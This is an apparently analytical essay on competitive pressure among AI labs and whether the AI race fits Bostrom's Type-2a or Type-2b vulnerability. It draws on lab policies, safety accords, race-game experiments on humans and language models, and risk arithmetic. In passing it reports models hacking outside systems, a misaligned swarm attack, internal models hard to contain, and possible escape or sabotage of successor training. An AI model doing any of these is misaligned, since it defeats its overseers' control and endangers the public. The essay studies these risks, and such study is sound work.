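There is some evidence that OpenAI executives knew of the problem. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a September New York Times report that they had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had quit and called its culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed. Robinson was well placed to judge the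 culture, but his complaint doesn't show whether it resulted from competition or from something else, such as fast growth or poor management.

On November 24, Axios reported that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. These models were far more powerful than the public ones, and both companies had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether future frontier models should permanently stay internal. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases.

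### Evidence of restraint

The same Axios report is also evidence of restraint. Anthropic and OpenAI were forgoing revenue by holding back those models, which a company that cared only about speed would already have sold. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back further.

It also said that keeping an AI model internal doesn't make it safe. An unreleased model can still escape from the company's computers or help build its successor. Rivals also can't see what an unreleased model can do, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model, such hidden capabilities make it harder for firms to sustain a slower pace.

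Both companies have also given outside groups access. In October, Anthropic gave six staff of the evaluator METR access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but can't veto them. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These groups publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Outside access adds to the safety margin and makes later cuts to it harder to hide.

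OpenAI's finances provide mixed evidence. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would postpone going public until it could "make confident safety decisions". Basu notes that OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion of private funding at the time, at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, and that it launched a large set of more autonomous products on the day the New York Times story appeared. The delay may have spared OpenAI some pressure from shareholders, but the company was still competing for customers.

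None of this shows how much risk any one decision added. Anthropic's old clause presumed that the company's own contribution would be small, and OpenAI's requires a judgment that its contribution is small before the company relaxes anything. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months, a misaligned swarm like the one in July could be capable of taking over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and might do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That is less than 1 per cent of world GDP, far below Bostrom's threshold, but Amodei expects the possible damage to keep growing if AI becomes more powerful without better safeguards.

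### The race as an experiment

Researchers can't observe how large safety margins would be if AI developers didn't compete, but they can put people in an artificial race and study how they respond to a rival. Domingos and Han did this with 341 participants. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues later gave the same game to large language models and compared the results (*Humans Are More Diverse*, 2026).

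Two players each run an imaginary AI company. In each round, both choose safe or unsafe development, and each sees the other's choice only after making their own. A safe choice moves a company forward by 1 step and an unsafe choice by 1.5. Unsafe development also has a higher immediate payoff: 2.4 instead of 1.0 if the rival chooses safe development, and 2.0 instead of 0.6 if the rival chooses unsafe development. The race lasts at least five rounds. From the fifth on, each round has a 20 per cent chance of being the last, so the average race lasts nine rounds.

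Whoever is ahead at the end of the race wins a prize of 100, and players who tie share it. But a winner may suffer a setback that wipes out the prize and everything it earned during the race. The probability of a setback is the share of rounds in which the winner chose unsafe development, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent that is fixed for the whole race. A loser faces no setback and keeps its earnings.

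The table gives a player's expected earnings, worked out from these rules, if each player makes the same choice in every round.

| Maximum risk | Both safe | Unsafe against a safe rival | Safe against an unsafe rival | Both unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109.4 | 5.4 | 61.2 |
| 60% | 59 | 48.6 | 5.4 | 27.2 |
| 90% | 59 | 12.2 | 5.4 | 6.8 |

At 10 per cent, unsafe development gives a player a higher payoff whatever the rival does. At 60 and 90 per cent, a player does best by matching the rival's choice, so the game becomes a stag hunt. Two safe players receive more than twice as much as two unsafe ones at 60 per cent, and almost nine times as much at 90 per cent.

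Domingos and Han also built an evolutionary model in which higher-earning strategies spread through a population. Some strategies copy the rival's last move. In Pham and colleagues' reconstruction, the model predicts unsafe choices 99.2 per cent of the time at the lowest risk level, 98.0 per cent at the middle level and 1.9 per cent at the highest.

People didn't behave as the model predicts. They chose unsafe development in 56 per cent of the first five rounds, averaged over the three risk levels. Domingos and Han found no clear difference in unsafe play between maximum risks of 60 and 90 per cent, a comparison they had registered in advance, although the model predicts a collapse.

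The rival's previous move mattered more. Players were more likely to choose unsafe development after the rival had done so, and when they had fallen behind. Their own first choice also predicted their later ones. Pham and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the human data, in which the rival's previous move accounted for 48 per cent of the total predictive weight, compared with the 20 per cent it would have had if all five factors had counted equally. Domingos and Han found these patterns in exploratory analyses, so they are less secure than a registered result, but they fit Armstrong and colleagues' "ratchet effect".

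Language models varied far more than the human average would suggest. Pham and colleagues collected 60 records of play from each of seven models.

| Player | Unsafe choices in the first five rounds |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| Humans | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73–83% |

GPT-5.4-nano came within 2 points of the human figure, but it played differently. The researchers sorted sequences of moves into eleven common patterns. People used all eleven, while just over half of GPT-5.4-nano's sequences fit none of them. Almost all of the two Claude models' sequences fit two patterns, each of which starts with a round where both players are safe.

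Pham and colleagues also ran races with three to five players, using small OpenAI models. Unsafe play didn't rise steadily with the number of competitors, contrary to what Armstrong and colleagues' model would suggest. GPT-5-nano chose unsafe development 33.1 per cent of the time when it was in last place and 19.7 per cent when it was in the lead, but this pattern reversed when the researchers told it to play a bolder executive.

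Language models may not always understand the game. Pham and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model outside the main seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97.4 per cent of the time, but it correctly worked out how a round would change the state of the race only 22.2 per cent of the time, and an expected payoff only 16.7 per cent. The model results are therefore weak evidence of how AI systems would behave if companies let them make strategic decisions, and even weaker evidence of how executives would behave.

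The human results have a different weakness as evidence about safety margins, which is that the game contains no risk externality. Unsafe players risk only their own winnings, and the loser avoids the setback. Real developers put outsiders in danger, which might make them more careful than the participants, or less careful because they bear only part of the loss. The experiment does support the narrower point that people take more risks when a rival has just taken one.

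### Attempts to change the incentives

On July 28, 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports the signers' view that no single lab can risk slowing down alone. This is good evidence that competitive pressure exists, because the signers, including senior executives, feel it themselves. It is weaker evidence that any particular safeguard was cut, and the claim is also convenient for a company that would rather not slow down first.

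The letter asks the US government to "support an international effort" to develop technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, as quoted in The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Nolan (2026) writes in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signers want the means to slow down "if it ever becomes necessary". They don't ask for a slowdown now, and signing doesn't commit anyone to anything. The blogger thezvi noted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter within a day. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its wording.

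Anthropic had already called for something similar. In June, its co-founder Jack Clark and Marina Favaro, who leads its research arm, the Anthropic Institute, wrote that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. Quartz (2026) reported that Clark compared the industry to a car with only a gas pedal.

By September Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, wanted to slow AI development as well as build the means to slow it. In 2023 he had thought a slowdown made little sense because researchers could learn little about the dangers of stronger models from the weak ones they had. He changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because of the July attack. He now argues that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if researchers use it to work on alignment, which means making AI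 systems pursue the goals people intend.

His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators continuing access, like that of employees, so that they can check its practices and report incidents.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

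Anthropic committed itself only to the first step, which doesn't limit its speed. The second step would, but it needs other companies to agree and, for some kinds of coordination, government support to overcome legal obstacles. The first step would help with the second by letting companies verify one another's restraint. Amodei says pacing "does not mean halting model training", and he expects progress to still seem fast. Until the second step happens, the plan doesn't change each developer's incentive to move quickly.

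Fudenberg and Koh report that Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI soon voiced support, and that critics warned government intervention could mainly protect the incumbents and their profits. Leading companies would benefit from an agreement among themselves to go slower if it also kept newcomers out, so their support doesn't by itself prove that they fear a catastrophe.

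On September 29, President Trump and six companies, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino lists the four layers of control that companies training and deploying frontier models should set up:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep it from hacking into other systems.
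2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal requirements. Gan points out that it has no penalties and doesn't address how fast labs develop AI. The accord does say that laws or regulations might eventually make sense. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, presented it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety, while Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start", according to Basu.

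The accord could still increase safety margins if the companies keep to it. A board committee that hears directly from auditors would make it harder for executives to ignore warnings. All five model developers that signed would also bear the burden of the controls, so none would lose much ground to the others by complying. But a company that secretly skimped on the controls would gain a little speed, and the only penalty would be embarrassment.

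The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on November 9. Six countries, including France and Canada, signed it with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised to have outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines and no common limits on risk or any limit on speed. The United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign. Sharing alerts might still help, because developers who learn about one another's accidents are less likely to underestimate the danger.

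A binding rule would reduce what developers gain by skipping safety tests, since a model that hadn't passed them couldn't legally be released. Amodei proposed such a rule in June in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. The US government would require independent tests of every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power, and could block the release of any model that failed. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three dangers worse. Developers could still train models as fast as they liked. Amodei compares the proposal to how aviation authorities treat aircraft.

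## Are the leading AI developers too few to count as a great many actors?

Bostrom would probably say they are too few. In the note that places a race to build superintelligence under Type-2a, he describes a leading developer that must either launch its AI before it is safe or give up its lead to a rival willing to take greater risks. Only a handful of companies could face that choice, whereas Type-2b concerns a large number of "individually insignificant" actors. But the note is two sentences long and considers a single launch. The answer might be different for a whole industry, together with its customers and investors.

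### From a nuclear test to an AI race

Bostrom's reasoning starts with Castle Bravo, a 1954 US test of a new kind of hydrogen bomb. The bomb's designers expected a yield of about 6 megatons because they mistakenly thought that only one of its two lithium isotopes would contribute to the reaction. The other contributed even more, and the yield was 15 megatons. Fallout poisoned people on islands downwind and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

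The Manhattan Project had earlier made a calculation with far more at stake. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller wondered whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the Los Alamos laboratory, ordered calculations, which indicated that it would not. Bostrom imagines a history, which he calls "Castle Bravissimo", in which the scientists got this calculation wrong and the first nuclear test ended life on Earth in 1945.

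That sounds like bad luck. But Bostrom counts a version in which the scientists knew of a small risk as Type-2a, because fear of a German bomb might have led them to run the test anyway. He applies the same reasoning to AI in his note.

The classification depends on whether the rivals would have waited if they could have relied on each other to wait. If they would still have gone ahead, no agreement would have prevented the disaster, and it belongs under Type-0.

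Hassabis and Amodei have both said they would favor a joint pause. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Amodei said he thought AI could surpass people at everything within one or two years, and that he wished the world had five to ten. If both men meant what they said about a pause, a disaster caused by their haste would belong under Type-2a.

Some risk would remain even with perfect coordination. In Gan's model, labs under a common rule still accept a 6 per cent probability of catastrophe. If a disaster resulted from a risk the labs would have taken even under the rule, it would be bad luck in Bostrom's sense. But a 6 per cent risk is not a Type-0 vulnerability, because that type requires devastation to be the default outcome.

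### Could one lab do it alone?

In a Type-2a vulnerability, at least one actor can typically devastate civilization by itself. No AI company has shown that it could do so today. Even the botnet attack that Amodei fears could happen within a year would fall far short of Bostrom's threshold.

The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* considers AI systems that could carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely, for example by manipulating how a company trains their successors. It recommends that each frontier developer make a strong argument that its own systems won't do this. A single company's systems would be enough for such a catastrophe. But Anthropic uses "catastrophic" more broadly than Bostrom uses "devastation". One of its thresholds concerns weapons whose consequences could be comparable to those of COVID-19, which killed well under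 1 per cent of the world's population.

Gan's model also assumes that a catastrophe at any one lab ruins them all. For three racing labs, the hazard summed over the whole takeoff is 1.39, which corresponds to the 75 per cent probability of catastrophe. Each lab contributes a third of that hazard, or 0.46, which on its own would give a probability of 1 − e^(−0.46), or 37 per cent. If the probability for the whole industry were 25 per cent instead, each lab's share of the hazard would give a probability of 9 per cent. If a thousand labs shared the original total of 1.39, each lab's share would give only 0.14 per cent.

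Neither 37 nor 9 per cent counts as slight damage. But both figures depend on Gan's assumptions about the total danger. They also cover everything a lab does during the takeoff, so one skipped test would add far less.

### What if one lab left, or slowed down?

One motorist who stops driving hardly affects the climate. Gan's results for different numbers of labs suggest that an AI lab leaving the race could matter much more when there are few labs.

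| Number of racing labs | Computing power for capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| 3 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| 5 | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

When the number of labs falls from three to two, the probability of catastrophe falls by 22 percentage points. A fall from four to three lowers it by 6 points, and a fall from five to four doesn't change it, because the remaining labs already spend everything on capability research except the 5 per cent fixed for safety. Gan holds the industry's total hazard constant at any given research share, so the differences come entirely from how hard the labs choose to race.

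The model probably exaggerates the effect of a lab's departure, because it removes the lab's computing power as well. In reality, rivals could buy the lab's chips, hire its staff and win its customers.

New leaders can also emerge quickly. According to the moderator of the World Economic Forum discussion, many people had thought a year earlier that Google DeepMind was lagging behind OpenAI, and the order now looked quite different. Amodei said that Anthropic's revenue had grown from nothing to about $10 billion in three years. Bloomberg Government's *Tech Chiefs at Davos Highlight AI’s Power as a Geopolitical Tool* (2026) reports that Hassabis said Chinese technology was only months behind American technology. If every American lab closed, AI development might therefore be delayed only briefly.

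A short delay can still be valuable. Bostrom points out that people who say "somebody else will" develop a technology tend to forget that they affect when it arrives. If they made no difference to the date, he argues, their work would be a waste of time. Even a month could matter if the technology is dangerous until defenses are ready. The argument about wasted work applies better to scientists than to companies, because a company can make money by taking customers from a rival without bringing any discovery forward.

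A lab could also stay in the race and become more careful. Bostrom says that one actor's caution "may not help much" in Type-2a but achieves "basically nothing" in Type-2b. Gan estimates that one lab's restraint brings 27 per cent of the benefit of a common rule, which fits Type-2a better.

Anthropic is more pessimistic about pausing alone. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. This could make the world less safe, although Anthropic says the situation hasn't arisen yet. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026), which models a race between two states, includes a similar case. When the leading state acts responsibly, the other may race if it sees a chance to overtake and thinks losing control of AI wouldn't harm it too much.

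Even if Anthropic is right, it doesn't follow that a leading lab is insignificant. An insignificant lab's pause would leave the world about as safe as before. A motorist who buys a bigger car doesn't influence other motorists, but GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by AI governance researchers, expects the company's policy revision to influence other developers. The researchers hope that others will copy its new risk reports, and worry that some will use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

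### How many is "a great many"?

Bostrom gives no minimum number of actors, and a simple calculation shows why it would be hard to choose one. Suppose for now that N labs would bear all the losses from a catastrophe in equal shares. A lab that adds some risk then bears 1/N of the added expected loss, and the other labs bear the rest.

| Number of labs | Borne by the lab that adds the risk | Borne by the other labs |
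|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 33% | 67% |
| 10 | 10% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 99.9% |

Even with only three labs, most of the harm a lab causes falls on others, and no row in the table marks a point where a few actors become many. But a lab's own share of that harm is more than 300 times smaller with a thousand labs than with three, and this difference can reverse its decision.

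Suppose a shortcut earns one lab 10 but causes 60 in expected losses, shared equally among all the labs. With three labs, the lab considering the shortcut would bear 20 of the loss and refuse. With six, its gain and loss would balance. With a thousand, it would lose only 0.06 and take the shortcut. If the shortcut earned 25 instead, a lab would take it even if there were only three. So the number of labs needed to create a harmful incentive depends on how large the private gain is compared with the total loss.

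The calculation doesn't measure how much damage each lab does. A superpower that launches a first strike also imposes most of the harm on others, but it is a clear case of Type-2a. If we also count people outside the industry, even a monopolist would impose nearly all the harm from a global catastrophe on the other 8 billion people. A large risk externality is therefore compatible with either type. Type-2b also requires each act to do only slight damage, and a large total danger divided among three labs is still large for each.

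### The people behind the labs

Counting only labs may miss most of the actors, since a great many people can pay for a frontier model even though few can train one. AI companies depend on investors, employees, suppliers, customers and governments, and many of these also gain from faster progress. Nielsen writes that everyone has an individual incentive to take part in creating human-level and superhuman AI, "insofar as they can", despite the enormous collective risk.

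Customers most resemble the actors in Type-2b. There are many of them, and they buy AI services for ordinary reasons such as saving time. If a company's revenue is $10 billion a year, a customer who pays $20 a month provides about one forty-millionth of it.

People who subscribe to AI services do damage less clearly than people who burn fossil fuels. Subscriptions help to pay for new chips, but serving customers also occupies chips that a lab could otherwise use for research. The money probably matters more than the occupied chips in the long run. But the lab decides how to spend it and how carefully to test its models, and the same subscriptions would do much less harm if every lab kept a full safety margin. A few companies also account for most fossil fuel production, but burning the fuel releases carbon dioxide however careful those companies are.

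Investors vary more in their influence. Someone who buys a few existing shares pays the previous owner, not the company. A fund that puts billions into a new round of financing may determine how fast a lab can grow. At the time of the World Economic Forum discussion, some observers doubted that labs without a rich parent company could keep going until their revenues caught up with their costs. A major investor in such a lab is a significant actor.

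Most employees add only a little to a lab's progress, and their employer can replace them. But they act together under one management, so it is doubtful that they count as separate actors. Bostrom notes that many American officers had the physical ability to launch nuclear weapons during the Cold War, yet he still describes the dangerous rivalry as one between two superpowers. AI may also reduce the number of employees at each lab. Amodei said in January that he could foresee Anthropic needing fewer junior and mid-level staff.

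Leading chip suppliers and governments are powerful but few. Amodei argued that refusing to sell chips to China was one of the most effective ways to gain time. Without those sales, he said, the race would become "a question of competition between me and Demis", which he was confident they could work out. That may be too optimistic, since it leaves out OpenAI and other American rivals, but it shows how much he thinks one government's export policy could change.

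*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) supports this view of the industry. It concludes from simulated races that few actors have enough resources and understanding of the risks, and that those few could increase the danger disproportionately by racing ahead. Simulated races are only weak evidence about real ones, but the conclusion matches the concentration of money and chips in a few companies.

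The argument that the people behind the labs count as the many actors therefore works best for customers, small investors and ordinary employees. If one lab closes, their money and labor can move to a rival, so together they make labs easier to replace. But a rule binding every lab could restore safety margins without changing what any customer does.

### Open models and falling costs

The number of capable developers could grow. Some companies release open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. Theft can have a similar effect. In the simulation games described in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, theft of model weights or algorithmic secrets was among the most common events. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) warns that if powerful models spread and can help with AI research, more actors will be able to do frontier development, making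 a coordinated pause harder.

Falling costs also let more developers reach a given level of capability. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train and the cost of matching it falls by two-thirds each year. After four years it would cost about $12 million, which thousands of organizations could afford. The most advanced models might still cost billions, so only a few developers could build them. The number of developers with dangerous models would therefore grow if the danger begins at a fixed level of capability, but not if only the most advanced models at any time are dangerous.

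More developers wouldn't necessarily make the problem Type-2b. If each had an independent 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk would be about 3 per cent with three developers and 95 per cent with 300. But each of the 300 could still do enormous damage alone, which is closer to Type-2a, or to Type-1 if the main danger came from the few who wanted destruction.

Work that makes dangerous models cheaper to build is a better candidate for Type-2b. Thousands of programmers might each publish a small efficiency improvement, for money or reputation, without building a dangerous model themselves. Together, these improvements could let almost anyone build a system that no one could control.

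Openness might also weaken the race. In Gan's model, if every lab published its findings about capabilities immediately, none could get ahead, and each lab's research would speed up all the others. The labs would then slow to the pace a common rule would set. But real releases come late, leave out private research and also reach foreign rivals. A company that releases last year's model while keeping its current research secret may therefore add developers to the race without giving up much of its lead.

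### Type-2a, Type-2b or both?

The main argument for classifying AI racing as Type-2a is how much power a few labs have. They make the decisive choices, a catastrophe at any one of them could be enough, and each can change how its rivals behave. Bostrom also lists AI among the technologies that might one day give states an incentive like the one a safe first strike creates.

The labs could still fit Type-2a even if several of them had to act before the harm reached Bostrom's threshold. In another note, he imagines regimes that each kill a very large part of their own population and devastate civilization only in combination. He calls this a special case of Type-2a, so an actor can evidently be powerful enough for that type without being able to cause the whole disaster alone.

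Personal relations can also help more in a Type-2a case than in a Type-2b one. Bostrom says that a safe first strike would be much less alarming if the rivals felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do. Similarly, a change of attitude among a few chief executives and heads of government could matter a great deal to the AI race, whereas a change among a few of the world's billions of motorists would achieve almost nothing.

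Supporters of Type-2b can reply that the labs have less power than they seem to. If a rival soon replaces any lab that leaves, no single lab controls the outcome, and each can tell itself that it contributes little. Customers and investors keep rewarding speed, whoever runs the companies. This explains well why the race is hard to stop, but an actor that can be replaced can still do great damage. An officer who fires a nuclear missile does enormous harm even if someone else would have fired it had the officer refused.

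The present industry is best classified as a mix of Type-2a and Type-2b. The race among frontier labs is mainly Type-2a, while the customers, small investors and programmers who sustain it behave more like the actors in Type-2b. The Type-2b part would grow if thousands of developers came to matter and none of them was very dangerous alone.

The small size of individual safety cuts doesn't change this, because Bostrom's definition counts actors as well as acts. Five labs that each make a thousand small cuts are still five actors. Each lab's chief executive could also stop all thousand of its cuts with one decision, a power no motorist has over other people's journeys.

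## Do many small risks of catastrophe add up as many small damages do?

Small risks of catastrophe can add up, but only if they are largely independent of one another, and they increase the probability of harm rather than the amount. Unlike car journeys, which each add carbon dioxide to the air, a thousand small cuts to a lab's safety margin may do no damage unless one of them ends in catastrophe.

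### A hundred releases

Suppose AI companies release 100 models, and each release has a 0.5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe that reaches Bostrom's threshold. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 minus the chance of getting through every release safely:

P = 1 − ∏(1 − p)

Here p is the risk of catastrophe from each release, and ∏ means that the terms are multiplied together. For 100 releases with a risk of 0.5 per cent each, the total risk is 1 − 0.995^100, or 39 per cent. Adding the risks would give 50 per cent, which is too high because it counts cases with several catastrophes more than once. The total risk reaches 95 per cent after 598 releases.

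Some dangers run continuously instead of arriving with a release, and for these it is easier to add up the hazard over time. If the cumulative hazard is H, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). Gan gives the example of 1 per cent a month, which comes to a cumulative hazard of 0.12 over a year and a probability of about 11 per cent. Hazards add up just as damages do, but each extra unit raises the probability by less than the last. A cumulative hazard of 1 means a 63 per cent chance of catastrophe, 2 means 86 per cent and 3 means 95 per cent.

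By contrast, 100 acts that each permanently destroy 0.5 per cent of today's world output would together destroy half of it without any bad luck, and one more would cross Bostrom's threshold. People would also notice early, because the first 30 acts would do as much damage as the Great Depression.

The 100 releases might instead depend on one shared unknown. Suppose every company makes its models safe by the same method, which has a 0.5 per cent chance of being useless. The first release causes a catastrophe if the method is useless, and no release does if it works. The total risk is then 0.5 per cent, whether there are 100 releases or 1,000.

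| | Damaging acts | Independent risks | One shared unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| What an observer sees after 50 | Output down by 25% | Probably nothing (78%) | Almost certainly nothing (99.5%) |
| What the next 50 add if all is well so far | Not applicable | A 22% chance of catastrophe | Nothing |
| Total after 100 | Output down by 50% | A 39% chance of catastrophe | A 0.5% chance of catastrophe |

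Halfway through either set of releases, an observer would most likely see an undamaged world. In that case, the remaining releases carry a 22 per cent chance of catastrophe if the risks are independent, but none if they all depend on one shared unknown.

### When risks share a cause

Real releases probably fall between these extremes. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that a common training method has a flaw, and the flaw would give each release a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. Each release on its own still has a 0.5 per cent risk. But the total risk for 100 releases is about 5 per cent, because if the flaw exists, at least one of them will almost certainly cause a catastrophe.

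Insurers already worry that one fault could cause losses for many policyholders at once, which *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) calls "accumulation risk". The paper judges this risk low or manageable for now, but expects it to grow quickly as businesses come to depend on a few model providers. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) contrasts a faulty model with a hurricane, which has an outside trigger and a measurable strength. The model has neither, and it can affect all its users at once.

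When many dangerous releases share a cause of failure, the chance that at least one ends in catastrophe is lower than if the risks were independent. But when catastrophe requires many things to go wrong together, a shared cause makes it more likely. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) considers ten safety techniques that each have a 10 per cent chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion. If the techniques always fail together, the chance is 10 per cent.

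The same is true of small accidents. Suppose each of 100 releases has a 0.5 per cent chance of destroying 0.6 per cent of world output. If the accidents are independent, losing more than half of output would take at least 84 of them, which is practically impossible. If instead one flaw would cause all 100 accidents, there is a 0.5 per cent chance of losing 60 per cent of output. The expected loss is 0.3 per cent either way. Dependence on the same few models could therefore turn small accidents into devastation.

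### What a clean record shows

A run of safe releases is only weak evidence that the risk per release is low. Suppose an observer thinks the risk per release is equally likely to be 0.5 per cent or 0.05 per cent. After 50 safe releases, the observer should lower the probability of the higher figure only from 50 per cent to 44 per cent.

It would take 598 safe releases to rule out a 0.5 per cent risk of catastrophe per release with 95 per cent confidence. But if the risk were that high, those 598 releases would have a 95 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, so companies can't safely test for the risk this way.

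A safe release is stronger evidence that the next will be safe when the risk in both has the same cause. In the training-flaw example, the chance that the flaw exists falls from 5 per cent to 1.8 per cent after ten safe releases, and to less than 0.03 per cent after 50. But safe releases are not evidence against the flaw if it only matters in models more capable than any released so far.

In Bostrom's worse version of global warming, the harm also stays hidden at first, but chemists could measure the carbon dioxide building up. No instrument measures the hazard from AI, so people have to rely on near misses, such as the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, and on tests that may not resemble real use.

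Late action can achieve more against risks of catastrophe than against accumulating damage. A government that steps in after 50 damaging acts can't recover the quarter of world output already lost. If it steps in after 50 risky releases that happened not to cause a catastrophe, it has lost nothing and can still avoid all of the remaining risk. But a run of 50 releases without a catastrophe also makes it harder to persuade anyone that action is necessary.

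Blame also differs between the two cases. When 100 acts each do a little damage, everyone who acted caused part of the loss. If the sixtieth of 100 independent releases causes a catastrophe, the 59 before it did no harm, although their developers took the same risk.

It can also be hard to tell who caused a harm when other dangers are present. Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020), in *Against the De Minimis Principle*, describe three substances that each add 0.5 percentage points to people's risk of death. If the risk was almost zero before, investigators can identify the victims. If it was 1 per cent, they can tell that a third of the deaths came from the substance, but not which ones. If it was 10 per cent, they can't distinguish the effect from random variation.

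### When does delay help?

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguishes state risks from step risks. The EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* explains that a state risk comes from being in a particular situation and grows with the time spent there. For example, an asteroid is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029. A step risk comes from moving to a new situation and generally doesn't depend on how long the move takes.

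A dangerous AI capability creates a state risk for as long as it exists, because someone could steal or misuse the model on any day. Each advance also brings a step risk, because nobody yet knows how the new model will behave. Delegation creates mostly state risk. For example, a system that chooses a firm's suppliers can go wrong at any time while it is in use.

Suppose AI goes through ten advances, each with a step hazard of 0.05, and there is also a state hazard of 0.005 a month.

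| Time per advance | Total step hazard | Total state hazard | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two months | 0.50 | 0.10 | 45% |
| Six months, with no safety progress | 0.50 | 0.30 | 55% |
| Six months, with safety work halving the step hazard | 0.25 | 0.30 | 42% |

Delay alone makes catastrophe more likely here, because it adds 40 months of exposure. It helps only if researchers use the time to cut the step hazard by more than 40 per cent, or to reduce the state hazard as well.

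Gan's model includes both a state hazard and a step hazard. At any moment, the total hazard is (h + k × speed) × e^(−S), where h is the state hazard at the current capability level, k is the step hazard per unit of progress and S is the stock of safety knowledge. Pausing capability research removes the step hazard immediately, while the state hazard continues but shrinks as safety knowledge grows. With Gan's numbers, a year of safety research cuts the hazard at every later capability level by 64 per cent, so delay is valuable. If the only risk were a constant state hazard, slower development would just increase exposure to it.

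In Fudenberg and Koh's model, all the danger is state risk, so a pause above the safety threshold doesn't end it immediately.

In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) argue that concern for humanity's long-term survival is usually a reason to speed up technological progress. If the hazard depends only on the level of technology, stopping forever at a dangerous level makes catastrophe certain, while doubling the speed of progress halves the time spent at each dangerous level and so halves the cumulative hazard there.

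The effect of speed on step risk is less clear. Trammell and Aschenbrenner let the hazard vary with the speed of progress raised to a power ζ. If ζ is 1 and policy doesn't respond, speed makes no difference, just as the danger of Russian roulette depends on the number of shots, not how quickly they are fired. Faster progress is more dangerous if ζ is above 1 and safer if it is below 1. In a later version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate that minimizes risk is typically positive and may easily be high.

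Their argument is about technology as a whole, but their counterexample may fit AI better. If protective policies and tools improve with time whether or not the dangerous technology advances, speeding up that technology can reduce the chance of survival to zero. Much of the disagreement over how fast to develop AI is about whether safety research mainly needs more time or, as Amodei thought in 2023, more capable models to study.

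Slower AI development also leaves more time for other disasters. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) points out that delay adds to natural and man-made state risks and exposes humanity to dangerous steps in other technologies. Bostrom judged the state risks of the world before advanced AI to be low compared with the step risk from AI, according to *Superintelligence 27*, a discussion of his book.

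### Does a chance of disaster count as damage?

A Type-2b vulnerability requires a "slightly damaging action", but a risky release that turns out well may damage nothing. Bostrom accepts "probabilistic" harm as enough for Type-2a in his example of a nuclear test that might ignite the atmosphere. He doesn't say the same about Type-2b, but it would be odd to count a chance of harm created by superpowers and not one created by ordinary people.

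Philosophers disagree about whether a risk that never results in damage is itself a harm. Rowe (2022), in *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?*, argues that it isn't, because such a risk doesn't interfere with anyone's interests. Bowen (2022), in *‘But You Could Have Hurt Me!’*, thinks risk is harmful in at most a small range of cases.

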